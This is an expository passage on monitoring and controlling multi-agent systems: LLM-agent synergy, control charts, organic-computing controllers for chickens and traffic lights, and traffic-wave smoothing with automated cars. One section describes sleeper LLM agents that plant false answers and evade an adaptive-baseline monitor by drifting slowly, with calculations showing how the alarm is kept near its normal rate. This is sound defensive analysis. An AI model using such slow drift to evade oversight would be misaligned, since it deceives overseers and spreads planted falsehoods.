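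I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next)

A positive score means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. The score can miss synergy because it subtracts redundant information once for every agent that carries it. Short games also produce spurious information by chance, so Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data.

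Only about 3.5 percent of individual games gave a p-value below 0.05, which is no evidence of synergy because chance alone should produce about 5 percent. The evidence comes from pooling the games. A test that combined all the p-values was highly significant, and a bias-corrected version of the score was above zero in all three conditions. The measure can therefore support a claim about hundreds of groups, but it wouldn't work as an alarm for someone supervising a single group.

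The instruction to think about others changed how the groups behaved. The guesses of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error only in that condition. Adding the third agent to the best pair improved the prediction by almost nothing, so the predictive information came mainly from agents aligning in pairs. The success rate did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both succeeded more often. Riedl interprets this to mean that groups need both different roles and a shared goal.

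Three other models, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, gave similar results, while groups of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept overshooting. All the experiments used the same game, which rewards agents for complementing one another. The results show that synergy can arise in groups of language models, but not how common it is in ordinary work.

### Control charts for groups of agents

Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to notice when a process goes wrong. An engineer measures something, such as the diameter of bolts, while production is normal, and calculates the average μ and the standard deviation σ. The chart raises an alarm when a new reading lies outside the range from

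μ − k·σ to μ + k·σ

With k = 3, readings that follow a normal distribution cause a false alarm about 0.27 percent of the time.

AI agents produce text, which has no diameter. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, turn the text into a single number for each point in time:

1. Ask every agent the same questions at each point in time.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers with an embedding model, which gives similar texts similar lists.
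3. Measure how much the answers differ between every two agents, and between different times.
4. Represent each agent at each time as a point in a space with few dimensions, so that the distances between points match the differences between answers as closely as possible.
5. Compare the whole set of points at one time with the set at every other time. Then represent each time as a point in the same way.

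In the experiments, the last step used only one dimension, so the chart could follow the system as a single line.

Helm and colleagues tested this with five agents that used GPT-4o mini. The agents had to answer 50 questions, 40 with permanent answers and ten with answers that changed over time. Each agent started with part of the answers and could learn the rest only by asking the others. Agents that never replaced an old answer soon got only about 20 percent of the questions with changing answers right, which was no better than chance. Agents that updated their memories did much better, so a group had to keep changing to perform well.

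A fixed baseline doesn't work for such a group. When Helm and colleagues set the limits using readings from steps 100 to 300, later readings repeatedly fell below the lower limit although nothing was wrong. They then recalculated the average and standard deviation at every step from the latest 200 readings. With this adaptive baseline, the readings stayed mostly within the limits.

To test whether the chart would detect an attack, the researchers turned one agent into a "sleeper". It behaved normally until step 400, then began to give other agents a planted answer, eventually 75 percent of the time. When the sleeper changed over 10 steps, the readings jumped and the chart raised several alarms in a row. When it changed over 800 steps, the chart's limits moved with the readings, and most readings stayed inside them. The other agents' accuracy also settled at a lower level after the slow attack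 than after the fast one.

Helm and colleagues repeated the comparison 100 times for each type of attack and for a group without a sleeper. To save money, they replaced the language model with a simple program that passed on planted answers about as often as the real model had. The slow attack again caused fewer alarms than the fast one. With wide limits (k = 5), the slow attack was almost indistinguishable from no attack.

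### How an adaptive baseline absorbs slow harm

A calculation shows why the slow attack worked. Suppose the readings have random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker moves their true value by 0.01 at every step. The average of the last 200 readings then lags the true value by about 1. The drift also spreads those readings out, which widens the limits at k = 3 to about 3.5 on either side of the average. A typical reading is therefore well within the limits, and the chance of an alarm at any step rises only from about 0.3 to 0.7 percent. After 1,000 steps, the attacker has moved the true value by 10 standard deviations. With a fixed baseline, a typical reading would have crossed the limit after 300 steps.

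A faster drift isn't necessarily easier to detect. Once a steady drift has lasted 200 steps, the typical reading is at most about 1.7 standard deviations from the average, whatever the drift's speed, because a faster drift also widens the limits. A chart with k = 3 is therefore likely to catch the drift only near its beginning.

A sudden jump to a new level also becomes undetectable if the readings stay there. Once the last 200 readings all come from the new level, the chart can no longer detect the jump, and an operator who missed the earlier alarms won't get any more.

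Helm and colleagues prove more generally that enough sleeper agents, acting slowly enough, can shift the system by a chosen amount, up to some maximum, while keeping the probability of an alarm as close as they like to its normal level. The proof assumes, among other things, that normal readings are independent and come from an unchanging distribution, which was not true even in the experiments. Helm and colleagues also suspect that no monitoring method can both tolerate all legitimate learning and detect every attacker, but they haven't proved this.

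Larger simulations, again without a language model, suggest that a small minority of sleepers can spread a planted answer without raising extra alarms. In one, 100 sleepers joined a network of 100,000 agents, each connected to about 1,000 others. The planted answer ended up in the memories of 57 percent of the other agents, and the chart raised no more alarms than in matching runs without sleepers.

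An adaptive baseline can hide gradual harm even when nobody intends it, because the baseline shifts along with the harm. If pricing programs raise profit margins slightly every month, a regulator that compares each month only with the previous few will see nothing unusual.

Another type of chart, called CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time. It may still miss a slow enough drift if the baseline is adaptive, because there is very little deviation to add up. A fixed baseline makes the chart add up legitimate changes too. Helm and colleagues suggest using CUSUM alongside the ordinary chart, since an attack designed to evade one may not evade the other.

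A fixed limit still makes sense for anything that shouldn't change. Forty of the 50 questions had permanent answers, so an observer that knew those answers could raise an alarm whenever the agents' accuracy on them fell below a set level, however slowly it fell. This would work for the other ten questions only if the observer had an independent source for their current answers.

The method isn't ready for live use either. It calculates the positions of all time steps together, so the reading at step 400 partly depends on later steps. A live version would need to fix the positions using an initial period, and an attacker active during that period could influence what counts as normal on the chart. The chart also doesn't show which agent caused an alarm. Checking each agent separately could help, but with 100 agents and a false alarm rate of 0.27 percent per check, there would be a false alarm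 about every four steps.

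## The observer and controller: supervising a self-organising system

Once an observer has detected a harmful pattern, a controller must respond without taking over every decision from the parts. Organic computing, a German research effort on self-organising technical systems, produced a general architecture for this. The name comes from a November 2002 workshop of the German computer science society, and the German Research Foundation funded a programme on the subject from 2005 to 2011. "Organic" refers to lifelike behaviour, such as recovering from damage, in ordinary machines and software.

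In *Organic Computing in the Spotlight* (2017), Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer describe robustness as the goal of the field and self-organisation as one means to it. An organic system isn't necessarily faster than a conventional one, but it should return to acceptable performance sooner after a disturbance. They also reject full autonomy, because people must keep ultimate control.

### How the architecture works

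In the version that Richter describes, the parts do the productive work by their own rules, while an observer and a controller supervise them in a feedback loop. If the observer and controller stop working, the parts carry on, though perhaps less efficiently. (A boiler that loses its thermostat has nothing left to switch it on.)

The observer works in five steps:

1. Monitoring: it samples data about the parts and the whole at regular intervals and stores them.
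2. Pre-processing: it derives further quantities, such as a car's speed from two successive positions.
3. Analysis: it calculates measures of the whole, such as the drop in entropy from the previous section.
4. Prediction: it estimates how these values will develop, which gives the controller more time to react.
5. Aggregation: it smooths out noise and condenses the results into a short description of the situation.

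The controller receives this description and can change what the observer measures, or how often, since an observer of a large system can't measure everything.

The controller should do nothing most of the time. When a measure leaves its acceptable range, the controller can change the parts' rules, their number and connections, or their environment. A group of lifts in an office building shows how it can intervene without changing the rules. Each lift stops at the nearest call in its direction of travel and turns round only when no calls are left ahead. A lift that falls behind meets more waiting passengers, makes more stops and falls further behind, until the next lift catches up with it. The lifts end up moving together like one large lift, and people wait longer. In simulations that Richter summarises, the controller hid some calls from delayed lifts so that they made fewer stops and sped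 up, which improved performance significantly.

To choose an action, the controller uses rules that link a situation to a response, each with a score. Level 1 of the controller picks the matching rule with the best score, applies it, waits for a fixed time and updates the score according to the result. The wait prevents the controller from acting a second time before the first action has had any effect. The update can work like that of the pricing programs, but without the term for future profit. For a score p, a reward r and a learning rate β, it is

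p ← p + β·(r − p)

With β = 0.2, a rule that had a score of 40 and earned a reward of 20 drops to 36.

Level 1 learns from experience, which is dangerous if a bad action can cause an accident. Level 2 therefore generates new rules and tests them in a simulation before level 1 may use them. The simulation can be slow because level 1 keeps responding with its existing rules.

### The chicken simulation

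Richter tested the architecture on simulated chickens. In crowded cages, real chickens sometimes chase a wounded bird and peck it to death, and farms can lose up to half their animals this way. The simulation began as a joint project of the University of Hannover and the city's veterinary university. The project showed that a few simple rules for each bird reproduce the behaviour.

Forty birds move on a grid of 30 by 30 fields, one field per time step, or "tick". A healthy bird wanders at random until it notices, within 15 fields, a wounded bird or another bird already following one, and then it joins the chase. The chase produces a crowd, although no bird has a rule for forming one. A wounded bird starts with 70 to 80 units of energy out of 100, loses one unit per peck, and regains one per tick when no bird pecks it. It dies at zero, and a new bird takes its place.

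The observer uses only data that a camera above the cage could supply: the birds' positions and headings, and the number of deaths. From these it calculates three entropy-based clustering values between 0 and 1: e_x and e_y for the two coordinates, and e_h for the heading. When a crowd forms, e_x typically rises from about 0.25 to 0.6 or more. The observer also reports the centre of the flock. Richter left out the prediction step.

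The controller can make a noise at that centre. Frightened birds flee from it and ignore wounded birds for another five ticks, which may give the victim time to recover. But noise also drains the birds' energy, and too much of it kills them, so the controller can't make noise all the time.

Without control, about 336 birds died in 10,000 ticks. Richter then tested 648 combinations of settings for a fixed rule, each in 20 runs. The rule makes noise if

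(e_x ≥ t_x and e_y ≥ t_y) or e_h ≥ 0.3

where t_x and t_y are thresholds. The best combination set both thresholds to 0.2 and made a noise of intensity 50 for five ticks. On average 91 birds died, 73 percent fewer than without control.

The same experiments show what happens when the controller waits too long. The table gives the average number of deaths in 10,000 ticks for different values of t_x, with t_y at 0.2 and a noise of five ticks.

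| Threshold t_x | Deaths with quiet noise (intensity 20) | Deaths with loud noise (intensity 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 179 | 114 |
| 0.2 | 177 | 91 |
| 0.3 | 169 | 215 |
| 0.4 | 223 | 312 |
| 0.5 | 241 | 341 |
| 0.6 | 241 | 351 |

Loud noise is the better choice only if it comes early. A higher threshold also makes the controller act less often, so some of the extra deaths may have occurred in crowds where it didn't act. But with the two highest thresholds, slightly more birds died than with no control, so the noise itself must have killed some of them. This is probably because birds in the middle of a dense crowd can't flee until those around them have moved, so they are exposed to the noise for longer.

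### What the learning controller achieved

Finding the best fixed rule took 12,960 simulated runs, which nobody could carry out on a real farm. Richter therefore also tested a controller that learned while the birds were moving. It used a learning classifier system, which builds up a list of readable rules. One rule was to make a noise of intensity 20 for seven ticks if e_x and e_y were both between 0.28 and 0.38 and e_h was between 0.77 and 0.87.

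The learner started without any rules. After each action it received a reward of 40, less 10 for each bird that had died, with a minimum of zero. It could choose among 15 signals, each combining a duration of five to nine ticks with an intensity of 0, 10 or 20, where 0 meant silence. The table compares the learner with the best fixed rule that used one of these 15 signals.

| Ticks so far | Deaths with the learner | Deaths with the comparable fixed rule |
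|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 17 |
| 5,000 | 86 | 83 |
| 10,000 | 160 | 166 |
| 100,000 | 1,348 | 1,755 |
| 1,000,000 | 12,210 | 17,676 |

The learner did worse at first, caught up before 10,000 ticks, and had 31 percent fewer deaths after a million ticks. It tried random actions throughout the run, which caused some of these deaths.

The comparison favours the learner, though, because the best fixed rule used an intensity of 50, which the learner couldn't choose. That rule lost about 9 birds per 1,000 ticks, while the learner was still losing about 12 at the end of its million ticks. The learner also intervened more than twice as often as the comparable fixed rule, although its count may include the times it chose silence.

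Richter had restricted the choice of signals because the learner couldn't learn with too many. Deaths fell over time with up to 39 signals, but with more the learner didn't improve within a million ticks, and in some runs it got worse. The restriction also removed the loud noise that worked best.

Some knowledge from the designer helped more than extra learning time. In another version, the learner only had to act when the clustering values crossed thresholds that Richter had set. With the best thresholds, 81 birds died in 10,000 ticks, fewer than with any fixed rule. Richter considers this comparison unfair to the learner that had to handle every situation, because designers often lack such knowledge and need a long series of experiments to get it.

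Level 2 was disappointing. Whenever the learner met an unknown situation, the program copied the whole simulation, tried each of the 15 signals once in a copy, and used the results as starting scores for the new rules. The copies were exact, so the model had no errors. Even so, the number of deaths changed by only one or two per 1,000 ticks, and the controller didn't intervene less often.

Richter gives several reasons. A signal usually kills zero, one or two birds, so many of the 15 signals received the same score and the test couldn't separate them. A rule's starting score also matters less with each use. Under the update formula above, with β = 0.2, its weight falls to about 11 percent after ten uses.

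The remaining reason is that the observer measured the wrong thing, or at least too little. The camera can't measure how much energy a bird has left. A flock of strong birds and a flock of weakened ones can produce the same three clustering values, even though a noise that is harmless to the strong birds may kill the weak ones. A test in one flock is therefore weak evidence about the next flock to which the rule applies.

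Entropy doesn't depend on which positions are occupied, so the clustering values also can't distinguish five birds in a compact cross from five in an L along two edges of a small grid. To check whether this mattered, Richter tried a scenario-specific measure that divides the cage into nine squares and reports the most crowded one. The learner did better with it at first but worse in the long run. The ambiguity did little harm here because simulated chickens are attracted to wounded birds and rarely take up the misleading positions. The entropy measure might fail in a system whose parts can spread out in other ways.

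### Traffic lights that learn

Traffic lights are a more practical use of the architecture. In a project called organic traffic control, each junction has its own observer and controller. The basic traffic light controller still runs the lights and may vary its timings slightly within fixed limits. The levels above it change its settings when traffic changes too much for those small adjustments to handle.

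The observer counts the vehicles per unit of time on each approach to the junction. Level 1 looks up the settings that have worked best for a similar flow, and scores them afterwards by a measure such as the average waiting time or the number of stops. If no rule fits, there is no time to develop a new one, so level 1 copies the rule for the most similar flow, widens the copy's range just enough to cover the current flow, and lowers its score slightly. If the widening exceeds a set limit, level 1 also passes the situation to level 2.

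Level 2 uses an evolutionary algorithm, which creates a set of candidate settings, runs each in a traffic simulator, and keeps changing and recombining the better ones. The best settings become a new rule for level 1. Because the trials run in the simulator, drivers are never exposed to the failed ones, whereas Richter's chickens were exposed to the learner's random noises.

The drawback is that this design depends on the simulator. Suppose the simulator predicts a delay of 40 seconds for one programme and 45 for another, while on the real road the delays would be 55 and 48. Level 2 sends the first programme to level 1. Level 1 will measure a longer delay than predicted and lower that programme's score, but it can't switch to the better programme because level 2 never sent it. Richter's remedy for large errors is to recalibrate the simulation with data from the real system. The recalibration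 has to be repeated because roads and drivers change.

Good settings for each junction alone aren't enough to make traffic flow well across a city. Neighbouring junctions have to coordinate to create a green wave, in which drivers reach one green light after another. At 50 km/h, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 300 metres, so the next light should turn green that much later. Both junctions also need the same cycle length, the time between one green light and the next at the same junction. If one uses 90 seconds and the other 80, the timing slips by ten seconds in every cycle and the green wave soon breaks up.

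In *Organic traffic light control for urban road networks*, Prothmann, Branke and colleagues (2009) describe a way to coordinate traffic lights without a control centre. Each junction uses only its own traffic data and messages from its neighbours. The researchers report that the system is efficient, but they evaluated it in a simulator. Their results are therefore evidence about modelled drivers and don't show what happens when sensors fail or real traffic differs from the model.

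Even with a good rule, a controller adjusts the lights too late if it responds only to traffic that has already arrived. *Concepts for Resilient Traffic Management based on Organic Computing* (Sommer and Tomforde, 2016) therefore investigates controllers that use traffic forecasts. In simulations based on realistic traffic in Hamburg, lights that adapted to forecasts reduced travel times and emissions. Forecasts add the prediction step that the chicken experiments lacked, but a wrong forecast can lead the controller to prepare for traffic that does not arrive.

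### One controller or many

The chickens had one controller for the whole cage, while the junctions have one each. A central controller can compare all parts, but with just ten junctions and four programmes at each, it has to choose among more than a million combinations. Each local controller chooses among only four programmes, but none is responsible for traffic as a whole.

A hierarchy is a compromise in which local controllers handle the details and a higher one sets goals or limits for groups of them. In the traffic example, a district controller might choose a common cycle length and let each junction's controller divide it among the approaches.

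More information doesn't always bring better control. Richter reports an experiment in which agents shared limited resources at four levels of conflict. Central control did better than local control only when there was little conflict. As conflict increased, local controllers were more efficient despite their limited view, although the researchers had expected central control to do at least as well at every level. A central controller could in principle make the same decisions as the local ones, so the result applies to these particular controllers and doesn't establish a general limit on central control. The researchers suggested combining both kinds and switching between them as conditions change.

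IBM developed a similar loop for computer systems at about the same time, under the name autonomic computing. A program called an autonomic manager looks after a server, a database or another resource by repeating four steps:

1. Monitor: collect measurements, such as the response times of a database.
2. Analyse: compare them with the goals, for example a limit of half a second.
3. Plan: choose a change, such as giving the database more memory.
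4. Execute: make the change.

All four steps draw on shared knowledge about the system and the policies people have set for it. Monitoring and analysis correspond roughly to the observer in organic computing, and planning and execution to the controller. IBM also arranged its managers in hierarchies, in which an orchestrating manager translates business goals into targets for the managers below it. According to Richter, the two approaches differ mainly in where they are used. IBM wanted to ease the work of administrators of company servers, while organic computing is meant for any large collection of devices that adapt to their users and surroundings.

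### Controllers that influence one another unknowingly

A hierarchy works only if its designers know which controllers affect each other. In *An Organic Computing Perspective on Self-Improving System Interweaving at Runtime* (2016), Tomforde, Rudolph and colleagues describe systems that influence each other through connections nobody specified. In 2007, for instance, a Windows update restarted computers worldwide at nearly the same time. The telephone service Skype ran its network on its users' computers, so it lost capacity just as many people were logging in again. Its automatic recovery routines could not handle the overload, and the service was unavailable for about two days. Windows updates and Skype's network had no interface between them from which their designers could have foreseen the problem.

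Systems can also influence each other through people. Navigation systems send drivers along quieter streets, and adaptive traffic lights respond to the changed traffic. The new signal timings change the travel times that the navigation systems use for their next advice. Each system may treat the other's reactions as ordinary changes in traffic.

Learning makes such influence harder to handle, as one of Richter's experiments shows on a small scale. Two learners controlled the chickens together and received the same reward. One chose the duration of the noise and the other its intensity. Because the right duration depends on the intensity, they did worse than a single learner at first and only caught up later. In another setup, Richter gave three learners one clustering value each, let each propose a complete signal, and averaged the proposals. These learners did better than the single learner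 from the start.

Tomforde, Rudolph and colleagues want systems to detect such dependencies during operation. The obvious statistical test, checking whether one system's performance changes with another's settings, can miss a strong influence. For example, two neighbouring junctions, A and B, might each choose between cycles of 80 and 90 seconds, with an average delay at A of 30 seconds when the cycles match and 50 seconds when they don't.

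| | B uses 80 seconds | B uses 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A uses 80 seconds | 30 | 50 |
| A uses 90 seconds | 50 | 30 |

If both junctions use each cycle half the time, independently of each other, the average delay at A is 40 seconds whichever cycle B uses. The correlation between B's setting and A's delay is therefore zero. A's own learner also has no basis for choosing between its two options, since both average 40 seconds.

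The influence appears once the test takes A's own setting into account:

1. Record A's setting, B's setting and A's delay in every interval.
2. Split the records into two groups according to A's setting.
3. In each group, compare the delays at A under B's two settings.
4. Shuffle B's settings randomly within each group and repeat the comparison, say, a thousand times. If the real difference is larger than almost all of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

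With more than two settings, or a more complicated relationship, mutual information can replace the difference between averages. If D is the delay at A, the quantity to calculate is

I(B;D | A) = Σ p(a)·I(B;D | A = a)

where a runs over A's settings and p(a) is how often A uses each of them. In the example, with delays that are always exactly 30 or 50 seconds, this gives 1 bit, while I(B;D) without the split is zero.

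Real delays also vary for other reasons, so the test needs enough data. If single readings have a standard deviation of 20 seconds and A takes 50 readings for each of B's settings, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 4 seconds. A difference of 20 seconds would stand out clearly. To detect a difference of 2 seconds equally well, A would need 100 times as many readings, and B's software might change before A had collected them.

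Several things can produce a false result. B may use a longer cycle at rush hour, when delays at A rise anyway because there are more cars. Comparing only intervals with similar traffic helps. Having B choose its cycle at random for a while is a better check, but it makes some drivers wait longer and requires the consent of B's owner. B may also affect A only after a few minutes, so the test should include B's earlier settings. Successive intervals tend to be similar, so random shuffling produces too many false positives.

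As with control charts for single agents, false alarms add up when there are many tests. One hundred controllers need 9,900 tests, one for each direction of influence in each pair. A stricter alarm limit would reduce false alarms but miss weak influences. Whatever the limit, the tests can't detect the influence of a system that isn't in the records. Skype's engineers, for example, would have had little reason to record the timing of Windows updates.

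When A detects that B matters, it can add B's setting to its description of the situation. This doubles the number of situations A needs rules for, and ten such neighbours multiply it by 1,024. Even with this information, A and B may fail to coordinate. If they use different cycles and both switch at the same moment to match each other, they can keep swapping cycles forever, like the network controllers that corrected the same gap. If only one junction may change its cycle at a time, the cycles match after a single step.

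## Steering a whole system through a few controlled parts

A learning traffic light has an advantage over most controllers because every driver at the junction has to obey it. On an open motorway, a controller may control only one car in fifty. That can still be enough to steady the traffic, because each driver responds to the car ahead. If a controlled car keeps a steady speed, the drivers behind it have less reason to brake. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) describes automated cars as regulating the traffic behind them in this way, even if they respond only to the traffic ahead.

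How far the effect reaches depends on the other drivers. Each car experiences a travelling jam, or stop-and-go wave, as a swing in speed. Suppose a controlled car passes on only a fraction r of the swing, and each human driver behind it enlarges the swing by a factor G. After n human drivers, the swing is

r·Gⁿ

times its original size. With r = 0.2 and G = 1.03, it stays below its original size for 54 drivers, so one controlled car in 55 would keep the wave from growing overall. With G = 1.1, it stays below for only 16 drivers. These numbers are invented and apply to small swings in a single lane, but they show why no fixed share of controlled cars is right for every road.

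### One automated car on a ring

A ring road is a good place to try this because the wave has to pass through the controlled car on every lap. With 20 human drivers, r = 0.2 and G = 1.03, the wave would shrink to 36 percent of its previous size each lap.

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated the Japanese ring experiment on a 260-metre track with 21 or 22 cars, one of them automated. A person always steered the automated car, but a computer could take over its speed. The researchers told the other drivers to catch up whenever a gap opened in front of them, so that they wouldn't smooth out the waves themselves. In each run, the researchers let a wave persist for at least 45 seconds before switching on the control.

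The main control rule, called FollowerStopper, holds a desired speed U unless the car ahead is too close. It repeats these steps many times a second:

1. Measure the gap to the car ahead and the closing speed w, which is how much faster the automated car is driving. If it is falling behind, set w to zero.
2. Calculate three distances in metres: x₁ = 4.5 + w²/3, x₂ = 5.25 + w²/2 and x₃ = 6 + w².
3. Take the speed of the car ahead or U, whichever is lower, and call it v.
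4. If the gap is above x₃, drive at U. Between x₃ and x₂, reduce the speed in proportion from U to v. Between x₂ and x₁, reduce it from v to zero. Below x₁, stop.

For example, suppose U is 7.5 metres per second, the automated car is driving at 7 and the car ahead is driving at 4. The closing speed is 3, so the three distances are 7.5, 9.75 and 15 metres. If the gap is 12 metres, the commanded speed is 5.5 metres per second. The automated car starts slowing early and gently, whereas a driver who keeps closing the gap has to brake hard at the end.

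The right U is the average speed of the traffic. A car at that speed covers the same distance in the same time as the others but with less accelerating and braking. In the first run, the researchers tried several values:

| Start (seconds) | Who controls the speed | Standard deviation of speed (m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (per car and km) | Flow (cars per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
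| 79 | driver, with a wave | 3.31 | 24.6 | 8.58 | 1,827 |
| 126 | computer, U = 6.5 | 1.69 | 18.0 | 3.45 | 1,780 |
| 222 | computer, U = 7.0 | 0.67 | 15.0 | 0.21 | 1,915 |
| 292 | computer, U = 7.5 | 0.64 | 14.1 | 0.12 | 2,085 |
| 347 | computer, U = 8.0 | 1.56 | 17.7 | 2.50 | 1,952 |
| 415 | computer, U = 7.5 | 1.14 | 16.7 | 0.31 | 1,938 |
| 463 | driver | 1.44 | 17.4 | 2.95 | 2,133 |

At U = 7.5 m/s, the standard deviation of speed was 81 percent lower than during the wave, fuel consumption was about 42 percent lower, and hard braking had almost disappeared. At U = 8 m/s, the automated car was faster than the traffic around it, so it kept catching up and having to brake. A wave returned, and much of the improvement was lost.

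The main figures compare the best interval under control, which lasted 55 seconds, with a 47-second interval when the wave was present. When the researchers returned to U = 7.5, the standard deviation was 1.14 instead of 0.64. Flow was highest after the driver had taken over again, perhaps because the drivers had got used to the track, so the gain in flow is less certain than the smoothing.

Two other runs used different rules. In one, a trained human driver held a speed that an observer had calculated from the previous lap. The standard deviation fell by about 50 percent and fuel consumption by 22 percent, so the effect doesn't require automation. In the other, the automated car estimated the average speed from its own speed over the last 38 seconds, about one lap. This reduced the standard deviation by 55 percent and fuel consumption by 28 percent, but flow fell slightly, and a second wave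 formed before the car damped it. The runs are good evidence that one car in 21 can calm traffic on a ring, but because there was only one of each kind, they are weak evidence of how large the effect is.

### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

A motorway has several lanes, and a wave passes each controlled car only once. To find out whether the method works there, four US universities formed a project called CIRCLES with car manufacturers. According to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*, they tested 100 cars in the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville from 14 to 18 November 2022. Along 4.2 miles of the road, 276 cameras on tall poles recorded the path of every vehicle.

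*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two levels of the control system. A central program estimated the traffic along the road and sent each car a target speed. A second program, in the car, used this target and data from the car's sensors to adjust its cruise control. The central program relied partly on commercial traffic data that were about three minutes old. A wave travelling at 20 km/h moves one kilometre in that time, so the program had to correct for the delay, using reports that the test cars sent every second.

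Much of the work was practical. Ninety-seven of the cars were Nissans that didn't accept outside commands, so the team built a circuit board that imitated presses of the cruise control buttons. They also hired more than 150 drivers. Early on, the team planned to have all the cars drive the same loop, but this would probably have caused a queue at one of the exits, so they split the cars between two routes.

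The 100 cars did not remove the waves, and nobody had expected them to. Lee and colleagues report two observations that suggest a smaller effect. On 16 November, when the controllers were active only 38 percent of the time, a large area of high fuel consumption appeared where all the nearby controllers were off. No area of that size appeared on 17 November, when the controllers were active 78 percent of the time. The team also followed one wave that weakened as it passed two active cars, grew as it passed four inactive ones, and weakened again as it passed several active ones.

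Neither observation shows that the controllers were the cause, because traffic varies from day to day. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since bad traffic can switch a controller off. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, report that the controller in their test car would engage only above 20 miles per hour, and that a close cut-in or hard braking by the car ahead could disengage it, as with ordinary cruise control. If the other cars had similar limits, their controllers would probably be inactive in the worst congestion even if active controllers did nothing to improve traffic. Lee and colleagues do not estimate the controllers' effect on the traffic as a whole.

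The best measurement comes from that single test car, a Toyota with its own control rule. At each moment the rule calculates three accelerations and uses the lowest. The first lets the car stop in time even if the car ahead brakes as hard as possible. The second brings the car towards a target speed, which can be the average speed of the car ahead over roughly one wave. The third is based on a prediction of what the car ahead will do next.

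Hayat and colleagues analysed one wave in the Toyota's lane on 16 November and compared the speeds of the cars behind it with those of the cars up to 1,400 metres ahead:

| Stretch behind the Toyota | Change in speed variance |
|---|---|
| first 200 m | −58% |
| first 400 m | −52% |
| first 600 m | −52% |
| first 800 m | −41% |
| first 1,000 m | −22% |
| first 1,200 m | −11% |
| first 1,400 m | +5% |

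The swings began to return about 600 metres behind the Toyota. The same wave passed through the whole stretch in a lane without a controlled car, which makes it more likely that the Toyota caused the difference. But the evidence comes from one wave and one comparison lane, and waves can weaken for other reasons.

The gap between the motorway's 52 percent reduction and the ring's 81 percent is larger than it looks, because the motorway figure is for variance and the ring figure is for standard deviation. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the motorway reduction is only about 31 percent in standard deviation, compared with the ring's 81 percent. Measured in variance, the reductions are 52 percent and about 96 percent.

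The engineering journal *IEEE Control Systems* published the project's articles together in February 2025. They include the final version of Lee and colleagues' account and *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, which covers the planning and the simulations used to evaluate traffic. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories derived from nine weeks of weekday mornings on the same road in 2024. It examines how much smoothing could reduce emissions, but those data can't show how much the 100 cars reduced them in 2022.

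### Too few cars, and gaps that others fill

Transport Topics' *Experiment Shows AI in Connected Cars Eased Rush Hour Congestion* reports that the project assumed 5 percent of the cars could reduce jams if they acted together. Almost exactly that share of the cars on the ring was controlled. On the motorway, Hayat and colleagues expected only 1 to 3 percent. With controllers active 38 percent of the time, the share under control at any moment averages 0.4 to 1.1 percent, and even with controllers active 78 percent of the time, it is at most 2.3 percent.

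The Toyota's range gives a rough estimate of how many active cars would be enough. If its effect lasts 600 metres and each car takes up 20 metres of lane, one car in every 30 in each lane, or about 3 percent, would need to be active, and these cars would have to be evenly spaced. In the simulations in *Numerical Investigation of Traffic State Reconstruction and Control Using Connected Automated Vehicles* (2020), how well control worked depended mainly on the average gap between connected cars. With one every half kilometre, the best method removed about 80 percent of the delay.

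Other lanes make the task harder. A car that holds a steady speed while the traffic ahead speeds up opens a gap. INFORMS (2023), an operations research association, points out that this may annoy other drivers or invite them to cut in. If one does, the controlled car has to brake, which can start a new wave. For example, under the FollowerStopper rule with U = 7.5, if another car cuts in at the same speed and leaves a gap of 5 metres, the commanded speed drops from 7.5 to 5 metres per second.

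*Virtual Rings on Highways* proposes cars that also respond to the traffic behind them, which gives the controller feedback on its own effect. The paper suggests that drivers would be less likely to overtake a car that takes their interests into account, but it considers only a single lane and leaves lane changes to future work.

A controller's estimate of the traffic can also be wrong. In one of the 2020 simulations, four connected cars met a wave before the controlled car did but sent no data, so the controller underestimated the width of the wave and failed to dissolve it completely. Hayat and colleagues had to prevent a more persistent error. If the radar loses the car ahead, the controller could keep using that car's last measured speed. If that speed was low, the Toyota would stay slow, and the gap would become too large for the radar to find the other car again. They therefore increase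 the estimated gap gradually while the signal is missing, so that the Toyota speeds up and catches up.

### How many parts are enough

Pinning control theory deals with the same question for networks in general. A designer "pins" a few parts by holding them at a desired state and relies on the connections to bring the others to it.

A simple case has many parts that each respond to the average of all. Let e be the distance of an uncontrolled part from the desired state. Left alone, the distance grows at a rate g, and the part moves towards the average with strength c. If a share p of the parts is pinned, their distance is zero. If the others all have the same distance e, the average is (1 − p)·e, and e changes at the rate

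g·e + c·[(1 − p)·e − e] = (g − c·p)·e

The distance shrinks if p is greater than g/c. With g = 0.02 and c = 0.5 per minute, p must be above 4 percent. At 3 percent, the parts still drift away, though more slowly than without control.

Now arrange the same parts in a row and let each respond to the average of its two neighbours. The stretch between two pinned parts can then contain n others as long as

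1 − cos(π/(n + 1)) > g/c

With the same numbers, n can be at most 10, so the designer has to pin one part in 11, or about 9 percent. Bunching the pinned parts together would waste most of them, because their influence fades along the row. In networks where a few parts have very many connections, the choice of parts matters even more. Xiaofan Wang and Guanrong Chen showed in *Pinning Control of Scale-Free Dynamical Networks* (2002) that pinning the most connected parts takes far fewer controllers than pinning parts at random.

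In motorway traffic, unlike in the row, drivers respond mostly to the car ahead. A controlled car therefore has little influence on the traffic in front of it, and it cannot affect a wave that has already passed it.

### When a few controlled parts make things worse

In the pinning example, controlling too few parts helps, but not enough. This is only because the example assumes every part moves towards its neighbours. If a designer has misunderstood how the parts respond, a small amount of control can have the opposite effect to a large amount.

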